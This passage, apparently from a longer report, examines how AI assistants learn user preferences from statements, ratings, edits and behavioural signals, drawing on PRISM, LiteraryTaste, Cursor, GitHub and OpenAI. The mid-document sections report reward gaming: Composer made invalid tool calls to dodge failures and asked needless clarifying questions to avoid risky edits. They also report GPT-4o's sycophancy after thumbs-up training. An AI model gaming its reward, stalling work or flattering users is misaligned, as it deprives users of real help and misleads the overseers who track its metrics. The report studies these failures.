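$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \text{baseline} + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik})\,x_{jk} + \text{error}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ measures how much response $j$ has of quality $k$, compared with the other responses to the same message. $\beta_k$ is the average number of points people give for that quality. $S_{ik}$ is how important the participant said the quality was, compared with her other answers, and $\gamma_k$ is the extra weight associated with higher stated importance. The baseline allows for differences between conversations, models and positions on the screen.

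The researchers measured the qualities using simple features of the text. They counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, counted cautious phrases for safety, and measured how close the response was in meaning to the request for helpfulness. In this test, which they had planned in advance, the average $\gamma$ was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08, so there was no clear evidence that stated priorities affected ratings. By comparison, each extra standard deviation of length, which the survey didn't cover, added 5.56 points to a response's rating.

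But a count of numbers and capitalised words is a crude measure of factuality. After each conversation, participants also rated how factual, helpful and so on their favourite response was. Their impressions of factuality were almost unrelated to the count, and most of the other text measures matched people's impressions little better. So Chen and colleagues tried two further measures. One combined all 12 of their text features, weighted by how well each predicted people's impressions. The other was the average impression that other participants had of the model that wrote the response, regardless of the response's text. The table gives the average $\gamma$ for each.

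| How the researchers measured the quality | Average extra weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Other people's impressions of the model | 0.93 | 0.23 |

(The first row differs slightly from 0.09 because these estimates use a different method.) People who said helpfulness was important to them gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found helpful. An effect of 0.93 points is still small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst responses in a conversation.

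A model that seems helpful usually seems factual and well written too. Across the 21 models, the average correlation between these impressions was 0.92, so the result might only show that people with certain priorities prefer good models in general. When Chen and colleagues removed this general impression of quality, the extra weight fell to 0.29 (standard error 0.08). When they matched each priority with impressions of a different quality, such as safety with creativity, the average was −0.06. So some of the link seems specific to the quality that people named. It was strongest for helpfulness and good writing, and there was no clear link for creativity or personal values.

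Part of the difference may also be statistical. Averaging many people's impressions gives a fairly stable number, while the combined text features predicted those impressions poorly. The impressions' advantage over the combined features wasn't statistically clear.

### Asking for shorter answers

Statements about length predicted ratings better. PRISM participants could comment freely on each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched the comments for requests such as "should be more concise" or "needs more detail". The search found a request for shorter responses from 7% of participants and a request for longer ones from 24%. An independent check suggested that about three-quarters of the detected requests were real, but that the search missed around four in five real requests.

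Participants who had asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. People usually gave 5.56 points for extra length, and this fell by 0.78 points for each standard deviation by which their requests leaned towards brevity. The effect held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations to predict later ratings. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities, however, did not detectably predict the weight they gave to length.

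A participant who asks for something shorter after reading three rambling answers is reacting to the same sort of material that she goes on to rate, so these requests weren't predictions made in advance. The analysis was also exploratory, and it found no detectable link between requests and the weight on length in the same conversation, which is puzzling because we might expect the link to be strongest there.

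The general preference for longer responses doesn't mean that most people want long ones, because the PRISM models were told to keep their answers below 50 words, and half of the answers had 57 words or fewer. A user who likes 80-word emails might well rate a 70-word answer above a 40-word one.

### Predicting one person's next choice

Chen and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of information predict which of two responses a participant will rate higher. A simple model of what participants like in general was right 65.8% of the time. They added one kind of personal information at a time:

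- Comments from the participant's other conversations, including requests about length, improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra pair in 770.
- Her past liking for particular models also added 0.13 points, although that gain could easily be chance.
- Her stated priorities didn't help, whichever way the researchers used them.
- The weights that she seemed to give to each text feature in her other conversations didn't help either.
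- Demographic details and experience with LLMs lowered accuracy by 0.55 points.

Replacing the simple general model with a more flexible one, still without any information about the individual, improved accuracy by 1.11 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in every 90.

People still differ in how much they value length. The researchers estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, both measured relative to the spread of each person's ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter response, other things being equal.

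It is hard to identify those people from about six conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated that person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. A standard formula applied to that figure suggests that estimates from a full history would correlate at about 0.29 with people's true weights. So even people who could describe their own taste for length perfectly would appear to know little about it if we checked their descriptions against such estimates.

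The main test avoids this problem by estimating $\gamma$ from all participants together. Noise in their ratings makes the estimate of 0.09 less precise but doesn't bias it towards zero. Poor measurement of the qualities themselves does bias it towards zero, which is why the choice of measure made such a difference.

Kirk and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from personal data. Their four models included a pooled model, which learned from everyone's PRISM ratings, and an individual model, which also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant. When participants saw the first four responses, they chose the individual model's 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. After full conversations, there was no clear difference between the two models' rankings, and their ratings differed by about 1.5 points out of 100.

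A third model had a written profile of the participant in its prompt. Some profiles included a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past ratings, while others contained only demographic details. People chose this model less often than a generic one with no profile (17.7% against 22.0%), largely because it wrote shorter responses. The researchers used small models and didn't tune the prompts, so a written profile may well work better in a stronger model.

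### How well do people know what they reward?

The PRISM analysis is poor evidence that people misjudge their own preferences, because nobody checked whether the responses were factual or safe. A participant could have valued accuracy, verified every claim and rated the responses accordingly, and a count of numbers and capitalised words would not have shown it.

The link with other people's impressions doesn't prove that people know themselves well, either. Someone who says she values helpfulness may favour models that seem helpful without knowing what makes them seem so. For example, participants tended to see longer responses as more factual. Someone who says she wants facts and then favours longer responses may be following her stated preference, if longer responses do contain more facts, or the length may have impressed her without her noticing. The data can't distinguish between these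 explanations.

Participants also explained each choice by rating how much each quality had mattered. These reasons were closely associated with their impressions of the chosen response (standardised association 0.55), but had little association with its measurable features (0.03 for the matching feature and 0.05 for length). So people described their impressions consistently, but they rated the qualities and gave their reasons together, after the conversation and in very similar wording. They may have worked backwards from the choice, and Chen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people explained choices they hadn't made.

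The answers people reward also depend on what they ask about. Extra length raised scores by about 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in open-ended ones, and it also raised them more when requests were longer. A single statement such as "I like short answers" can't describe a preference that changes with the request, even if the person knows her own preferences well.

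Slovic proposed a more radical explanation in 1995, that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked. If so, an assistant that combines a statement with a choice is averaging answers to two different questions. In the PRISM results, requests from earlier conversations predicted how people later rated length, which is evidence against an extreme version of this view. The results are compatible with a milder version, in which people have some lasting tastes and construct their other preferences when asked.

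### Stated tastes in fiction

Taste in fiction is more personal than taste in factual answers, so stated preferences might matter more there. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 readers about how often and why they read, which genres they enjoy, and how much they care about qualities such as rich characters or surprising plots. Each reader then chose between 100 pairs of 150-word passages. Three readers saw each set of pairs, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

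Chung and colleagues compared how well survey answers and past choices predict a reader's other choices. An LLM, o4-mini, was right 61.4% of the time using only the survey answers and demographic details. A small network that converted the same information into weights reached 62.4%, or 63.4% for readers whose choices it hadn't trained on. A larger model trained on 90 of one reader's choices, without any survey information, reached 75.7%. They conclude that stated preferences are of limited use.

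That comparison overstates how accurately past choices predict new ones. The researchers tested the larger model on ten choices at a time, checked its accuracy after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the best result. If the model had guessed at random, independently in each round, its best score would have averaged about 74%. Successive rounds of training give similar results, so the actual overstatement must be smaller, but it could account for much of the lead. A simpler model that also learned from one reader's choices, without this selection, was right 62.4% of the time, no better than the survey.

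The survey's figures are also hard to interpret. The network learned both what readers like in general and how their preferences vary with their survey answers, so some of its 63.4% accuracy must come from tastes that most readers share. The study doesn't give the network's accuracy without the survey, so it's unclear how much.

Chung and colleagues offer three reasons why the survey might predict choices poorly. The questions may not have covered what mattered, 60 readers may be too few to learn from, or stated tastes may conflict with actual ones. The passages are another difficulty, because a reader who says she loves a surprising plot can hardly show it by choosing between two random 150-word extracts.

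### Statements after two years

To guide an assistant for long, statements also need to stay accurate. In 2023, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements in 2025, 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used LLMs every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

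Agreeing with a statement isn't the same as writing it again, though. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, and a vague statement is easy to endorse. When people could revise their statements, 46.8% did, with an average edit distance of 121. If that distance counts characters, as is usual, it is about the length of a sentence. Kirk and colleagues also used an LLM to group the specific wishes in the old and new statements, and found that only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

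These results concern what people say they want. Kirk and colleagues didn't ask participants to re-rate the 2023 responses, so we don't know whether their ratings were as stable as their stated preferences. Models trained on the old ratings still did well two years later, but most of their advantage came from the pooled data, which reflects what people have in common.

### Edits are the missing comparison

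None of these studies asked people to edit an AI's draft. The closest evidence comes from research in which one group edits and another judges. In *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and co-authors hired professional writers to edit paragraphs by LLMs, then asked experts to compare versions. The experts mostly preferred text that other experts had edited. This suggests that skilled editors improve a text by their profession's standards, but it doesn't show that a person's edits match her own choices.

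Edits by one group may not suit another. In a study by Chung and colleagues, only six of 60 readers chose passages by people more often than passages by LLMs. An assistant that learned from professional writers' edits might therefore move away from what many readers would pick.

The four channels form six pairs. The table lists what these studies, and the email study by Shaikh and colleagues described earlier, have compared in the same people.

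| Channels | Compared in the same people |
|---|---|
| Statement and choice | Yes, with ratings in PRISM and with picks in LiteraryTaste |
| Statement and demonstration | Indirectly: 16 people judged emails based on their own prompts and on their own example emails |
| Choice and demonstration | Only for one person, who was on the research team |
| Statement and edit | No |
| Choice and edit | No, only with different people editing and choosing |
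| Edit and demonstration | No |

Training on edits depends on whether people express the same preference when they edit as when they choose. Using DPO to learn from an edited email means assuming that the user would choose her version over the draft. That is plausible when she deletes a paragraph she dislikes, but less certain when she fixes one sentence after another, because she is looking at details and may never compare the two versions as a whole. The experiments with bets show that people can weigh features differently in two tasks, but they don't show whether editing and choosing differ in this way.

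Researchers could test whether people prefer their own edits by showing them a draft and their edited version some weeks later, in random order, and asking which they would send. The delay would help because people may favour a version they recognise as theirs. If they often chose the original draft, edits would be less reliable as comparisons than current methods assume.

A fuller test would have the same people state how long they want their emails to be, pick between drafts, edit drafts and write emails, and do each of these twice. The repetition would show how noisy each channel is. Suppose the preference for brevity that researchers infer from picks has a correlation of 0.3 with the one they infer from edits. That sounds low, but it has to be judged against how well each channel agrees with itself. If the correlation between two rounds of picks is 0.4 and between two rounds of edits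 0.5, the usual correction gives

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.67$$

A corrected correlation close to 1 would suggest that picks and edits both measure a single preference, with some noise. At 0.67, they would overlap substantially, but each would also reflect something the other doesn't. The researchers would also have to compare the averages, because the correlation could be perfect even if everyone's edits implied emails 50 words shorter than their picks did. An assistant would then still have to decide which length to use.

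## What happens when deployed products learn from what users do?

Companies already train AI products on users' behaviour, even though nobody has tested whether people express the same preference when they edit as when they choose. These products improve on the measures the companies track, but some models have learned to score well on them without giving users more of what they want.

### How Cursor turns behaviour into reward

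Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which reads and changes a programmer's files. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer on the reactions of people at work:

1. The current version of Composer works for ordinary users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's software converts those responses into rewards.
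3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. The company runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if it does no worse than the old one.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because people's reactions to an old version are less useful for improving the current one. The rewards are also noisy, and each cycle uses billions of tokens of interactions. Cursor trains on real interactions despite these difficulties because it can simulate programmers much less accurately than their computers.

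Cursor doesn't publish its reward formula, but it reports two measures of behaviour from an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, in which different groups of users got different versions of the product. By its account, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

The gains are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. For example, if the percentages are relative and 80% of edits persisted before, about 81.8% would persist afterwards. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints. An edit can also persist because nobody read it, just as a user may send an email draft unread.

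### Two ways around the reward

Composer works through tool calls, which are commands to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

A hypothetical example shows why this raises the model's average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for an edit the user keeps and −1 for one the user rejects, and half of all tasks are easy. The model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, so its average reward is 0.1. If it makes a broken call on every hard task, only the easy tasks remain in the data, and its average reward rises to 0.8 even though it now completes 45% of all tasks instead of 55%.

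A model can learn to make broken calls even from data that leaves them out, probably because each failure makes valid calls less probable on hard tasks. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more probable. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second failure was harder to spot. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it couldn't lose anything on code it hadn't written. With the same invented rewards, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept is worth −0.2 on average, while a question is worth 0. Cursor couldn't just penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But under the original reward, the model never had a reason to stop asking, and edits would have become much rarer if Cursor hadn't noticed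 the trend and changed the reward.

In both cases the programmer wanted working code, but the reward did not penalise one way of failing to provide it. An email assistant that learns to minimise how much users edit its drafts could similarly score well by not writing any, since users would have nothing to edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in a real product, because users who need to finish their work will reject behavior that a benchmark would accept. That helps only if the company records the users' frustration. The reward was encouraging Composer's needless questions, and Cursor caught them by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

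GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. An LLM with written criteria supplies the reward when the feature's model is trained, and programmers' behaviour then helps GitHub decide which model to release. This keeps the model from training directly on clicks, but GitHub can still end up choosing a model that scores well on the behavioural measure without helping programmers more. In the November release, programmers accepted suggestions at a 26.5% higher rate but saw them at a 24.5% lower rate. If both changes are relative and the acceptance rate is per suggestion shown, programmers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions overall (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955). That may still be an improvement for those who had complained of too many interruptions. Others had asked for more suggestions, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't show whether they are better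 off.

### What thumbs-up taught GPT-4o

A reward can also mislead even when it records users' reactions accurately. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

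The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60. Only the weights have changed, and the thumbs ratings still correctly reflect which reply users enjoy more.

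It's unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report testing the update without the thumbs data.

The company's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. Its A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

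In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If someone asks whether to send an angry resignation email, she may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages her. A month later she'll know more about whether the advice was good, but no one will be asking her to rate it.

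### What follow-up messages reveal

A message such as "too long, and leave out the greeting" gives an assistant much more information than a thumbs-down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this kind of feedback in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and the LMSYS chats came from a website where people compare models.

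The researchers counted praise as positive feedback and four kinds of message as negative: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing one out and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In 30 of 34 WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback. Most of that feedback was negative, as was most feedback throughout both collections. These figures depend on a broad definition, under which "Could you label the y-axis?" counts as negative. The user may have been happy with the graph and thought of an improvement.

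Praise was a poor guide to good behaviour. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, partly because some users praised the model for helping them get round its safety rules. Training a system to repeat every praised reply would reinforce that behaviour too.

Finding the feedback automatically is also difficult. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Two of the researchers who labelled the same conversations agreed fairly well (Cohen's κ = 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so ambiguous messages probably don't explain most of these errors.

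Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to the requests that had led to complaints, using either the request alone or the request, the original reply and the complaint. They used SFT to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new replies. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat data.

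| What the model trained on | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, labelled as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
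| The same, but written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions. On the harder questions, it did worse than ignoring the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had at the start. Most of the improvement in the other rows came from copying a stronger model, since new replies to random requests worked about as well as new replies to requests that had drawn complaints.

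Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. If training pairs the first message with a vegan recipe, the model learns to assume that people who ask for pasta are vegan. The clinicians' edits caused a similar problem by adding facts that the system couldn't have known.

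Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an LLM to judge which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It accepted 47.9% of them, and a human checker agreed with 86% of the verdicts in a sample. Like the clinicians' personal edits, the rejected complaints may still help an assistant learn one person's preferences.

They also argue that earlier tests underrated feedback because LLM judges often fail to recognise the improvements. To check this, they planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, four versions of each, and had two models revise the answers with and without simulated feedback that explained the fix. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. An LLM judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint, and the two revisions were then compared directly. For cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, the last column of the table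 gives the share in which the direct comparison favoured that revision, with ties counted as errors.

| Complaints and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge favoured the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Simulated, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

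Feedback indicating only that the answer was wrong still helped, but less, with gains of 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen on a smaller set.

The results with planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, but the results with real complaints are weaker. The LLM's verdicts on whether a revision addressed a real complaint matched a human's only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). A revision that follows a complaint also isn't always better. If the complaint was mistaken, the judge may have been right to prefer the other version.

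The judges' inability to see the user's complaint explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. When their reward model compared new LMSYS replies without seeing the complaint, it favoured replies that used the complaint 19% of the time. When it could see the complaint, it favoured them 48% of the time, which still gave them no advantage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on feedback, though they expect their findings to hold in training.

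### Who gives feedback at all

Thumbs and complaints come only from users who bother to react. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorted the users behind 1,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant by how they had reacted over 30 days. Silent users reacted to fewer than 1% of their prompts, and light users reacted occasionally but fit no other group. Critical users reacted mostly negatively, lenient users reacted mostly positively, and expressive users gave many reactions of both kinds.

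Silent and light users made up 65.6% of the sample. Their share on the platform is probably higher, because the researchers started from conversations that contained negative feedback and made sure to include enough lenient and expressive users.

The groups may want different things. Hong and colleagues compared replies written with and without a short profile of the user, and used a reward model to estimate which the user would prefer. Its estimates favoured the personalised reply for 62.8% of expressive users and 61.3% of critical ones, but only 39.5% of silent users and 38.1% of light ones. The figure for the whole sample was 45.2%. A company that heard only from its expressive and critical users would have concluded that personalisation was a success. However, these are a model's estimates, and Hong and colleagues did not ask the silent users which reply they preferred.

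Feedback can overrepresent the users who react most often. Suppose 80% of users like short replies and react to 1% of the replies they get, while 20% like long replies and react to 20%. For every 1,000 replies, the first group provides 8 reactions and the second 40, so five-sixths of the feedback comes from people who like long replies. If the company knew these rates, it could correct for them by weighting each reaction from the first group 20 times as much. But weighting can't account for users who never react, and the few people in a quiet group who do react may not be typical of that group.

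The same problem arises with one person. If a user comments only when an email is too long, the assistant gets complaints about length but no evidence that most drafts suited her. If it treats her comments as a fair sample of her reactions, it will keep shortening its drafts.

People also differ in how easily they give a thumbs-up. Suppose the chance that user $u$ likes a reply $y$ is

$$P(\text{like}) = \sigma\big(r(y) + c_u\big)$$

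where $c_u$ is how lenient she is. A like may then reflect a good reply or a generous user. When she chooses between two replies, $c_u$ adds equally to both and cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model. This is a reason to expect choices to train better reward models than single ratings do.

Hong and colleagues' results fit that expectation but don't test it cleanly. They trained reward models on different signals and checked them on 800 pairs of replies where users' behaviour had indicated which was better. One type of training pair came from users who had asked for a new reply, and the researchers assumed the later reply was better.

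| Training signal | Type of reward model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes of single replies | LLM that scores one reply | 52.8% |
| Requests for a new reply | Bradley–Terry | 59.5% |
| Choices between two replies | Bradley–Terry | 61.4% |
| Requests for a new reply | LLM that compares two replies | 76.9% |

The model trained on single ratings barely beat guessing, but it was also a different type of model. Model type can matter more than the training signal. The models in the second and fourth rows were trained on the same signal, and changing the type added 17 points. The test pairs also came from choices and requests for new replies, which favours models trained on those signals. A fairer comparison would train one type of model on both signals and also test how well it predicts likes.

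### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies have learned from users' behaviour for much longer than chatbot companies have. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. In its own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with posts in chronological order.

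In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranking showed them. For each of 806 people in the United States, they collected the first ten tweets in the person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

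Users rated tweets from the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed, and they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). So the extra time people spent on the platform was a poor sign that they wanted these tweets, particularly the political ones.

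These answers were closer to ratings than to general statements of preference. They could also reflect what people think they ought to want. Milli and colleagues can't rule that out, but the weak preference for the ranked feed shows that engagement and people's answers measure different things.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by those answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's ranking. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

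These results may not carry over to a real feed, because the study chose from only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked, and a platform could choose from far more. The study also captured only one moment, and people might feel differently after weeks with a calmer feed. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with weekly surveys that compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they still enjoyed the platform.

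## When statements and behaviour disagree, which should the system follow?

It depends on why they disagree. Suppose a user tells her assistant to keep its answers short. The assistant then offers her two answers to each of ten questions, and she picks the longer one eight times. The table lists five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| She picks carelessly | She picks differently when she sees the same pair again | Keep answers short and give her picks less weight |
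| Her preference depends on the request | Her long picks are mostly for one kind of question | Write long answers to those questions only |
| She has changed her mind | She picked short answers until last month and long ones since | Follow the recent picks and check with her |
| Her statement was imprecise | She picks long answers that contain more, but rejects padded ones | Replace "short" with "no padding" |
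| She picks answers she later regrets | She picks long answers, then complains about the time they take | Keep answers short |

Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this. If someone prefers short answers and has a β of 0.5, the probability that she picks the longer answer at least eight times out of ten is less than 1%. But this calculation assumes that the answers differ only in length. If the assistant's short answers tend to leave out something she needs, she could pick the longer one every time and still want short answers.

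The system may also be measuring the wrong thing. A user who asks for "short" answers may mean quick to read, and so choose a 200-word list over a dense 120-word paragraph. A system that counts words would record that choice as contradicting her request.

With enough data, the system could tell most of these explanations apart. Even then, if she picks the long answers every day and later regrets it, someone has to decide whether her picks or her regrets should count.

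### The case for behaviour

A user picking between two answers can see what the shorter one leaves out, but when she types "keep it short", she is thinking about answers in general and may not consider what she would lose. Chen and colleagues cite decades of research in which the weight people said they gave to different pieces of information only partly matched the weight inferred from their judgements. They also cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their judgements with a plausible theory, and that these explanations are accurate only when the theory happens to be right.

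People also say they want things for reasons other than wanting them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this only to impress her friends. A system that keeps serving her toast on the grounds that it is what she really wants is paternalistic.

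But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that Alice might instead be trying to eat more healthily and choosing cake in moments of weakness. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so it can't show which description is right.

### The case for considered preferences

In 2008 the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguished the preferences that explain a person's choices from those that represent her actual interests. They argued that the two are more likely to differ when people accept a default, face complicated options, have little experience, are the target of marketing, or choose between benefits now and benefits later. They treated self-reports as one source of evidence about people's interests, but not as one that should always override others, such as the choices people make once they have experience.

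*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that learns from behaviour to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user two selves. The considered self wants to see some items in a feed and then stop. The impulsive self sometimes carries on to the next item regardless. Let $\bar v$ be the average value of an item while the considered self is interested, and $W$ the value of the time it takes. After each item, she stays interested with probability $q$, and the item hooks her impulsive self with probability $p$. If she visits, the average length of her session and her average net benefit are

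$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers the items she sees on impulse. The table uses invented values, with $\bar v = 1.4$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | Items she wants | Items on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
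| More interesting | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Harder to put down | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Harder still | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same length, so a platform that records only session length can't tell them apart, even though she gets more than twice as much from the second. If the platform makes the feed any harder to put down than in the last row, her net benefit becomes negative and she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how hard its feed is to put down, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform in their model wants to make users happy, but it wrongly treats long sessions as a sign that they are.

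In this model, the considered self also decides whether to visit, so a decision the user makes in advance is better evidence of what she wants than her behaviour during the visit. By the same reasoning, a length setting that she took time to choose may deserve more weight than ten quick picks.

But the model is built on the assumption that the considered self has the real preferences, so it can't show that we should side with that self. Statements can also be as impulsive as any pick. A user may type "keep it short" in irritation after one rambling answer. And impulsive choices can be good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, would be happy for the host to refill a bowl of salad.

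Some evidence suggests that in-the-moment judgements reward the wrong things in AI models too. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on people's preferences made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded both traits in short conversations, but the researchers warn that the traits could be harmful over time. Participants also viewed personalisation more favourably when it relied on ratings or stated preferences than when it drew inferences from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles. This suggests that people like to be asked, but it doesn't show that they want their words to override their choices, because they favoured ratings as well as stated preferences.

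### What if there is no settled preference?

Both positions assume that the user already has a preference about length, which the system has to find. If people construct many of their preferences when asked, as Slovic argued, her statement and her picks could both be sincere and free of mistakes. Chen and colleagues mention a theory that people think more abstractly about distant things. A user may value brevity when asked about answers in general, but value the extra example when she has a particular answer in front of her.

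*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that a person's values may not fit on a single scale. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

This position explains why the conflict may persist however much data the system collects. It also makes the developer responsible for how the system asks, because the question partly determines the answer. But a general standard for assistants doesn't determine whether this user's next answer should have 80 words or 200, and the PRISM results on length suggest that some tastes last. A developer who thinks users have no settled preferences may also feel free to create convenient ones.

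For something as minor as length, an assistant can draw on all three positions. It could follow her statement by default, start to doubt it if she repeatedly chooses against it, and let her decide after seeing examples of both. Turning this into a rule a system can apply is harder.

### Pooling all the evidence

The standard rule is the one from reward-rational choice, which multiplies together the likelihoods of everything the person has said and done.

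*Mavrl* (2026) describes a method that learns one representation of the reward from several types of feedback. It models each type with its own likelihood, so developers don't have to set the balance between them by hand.

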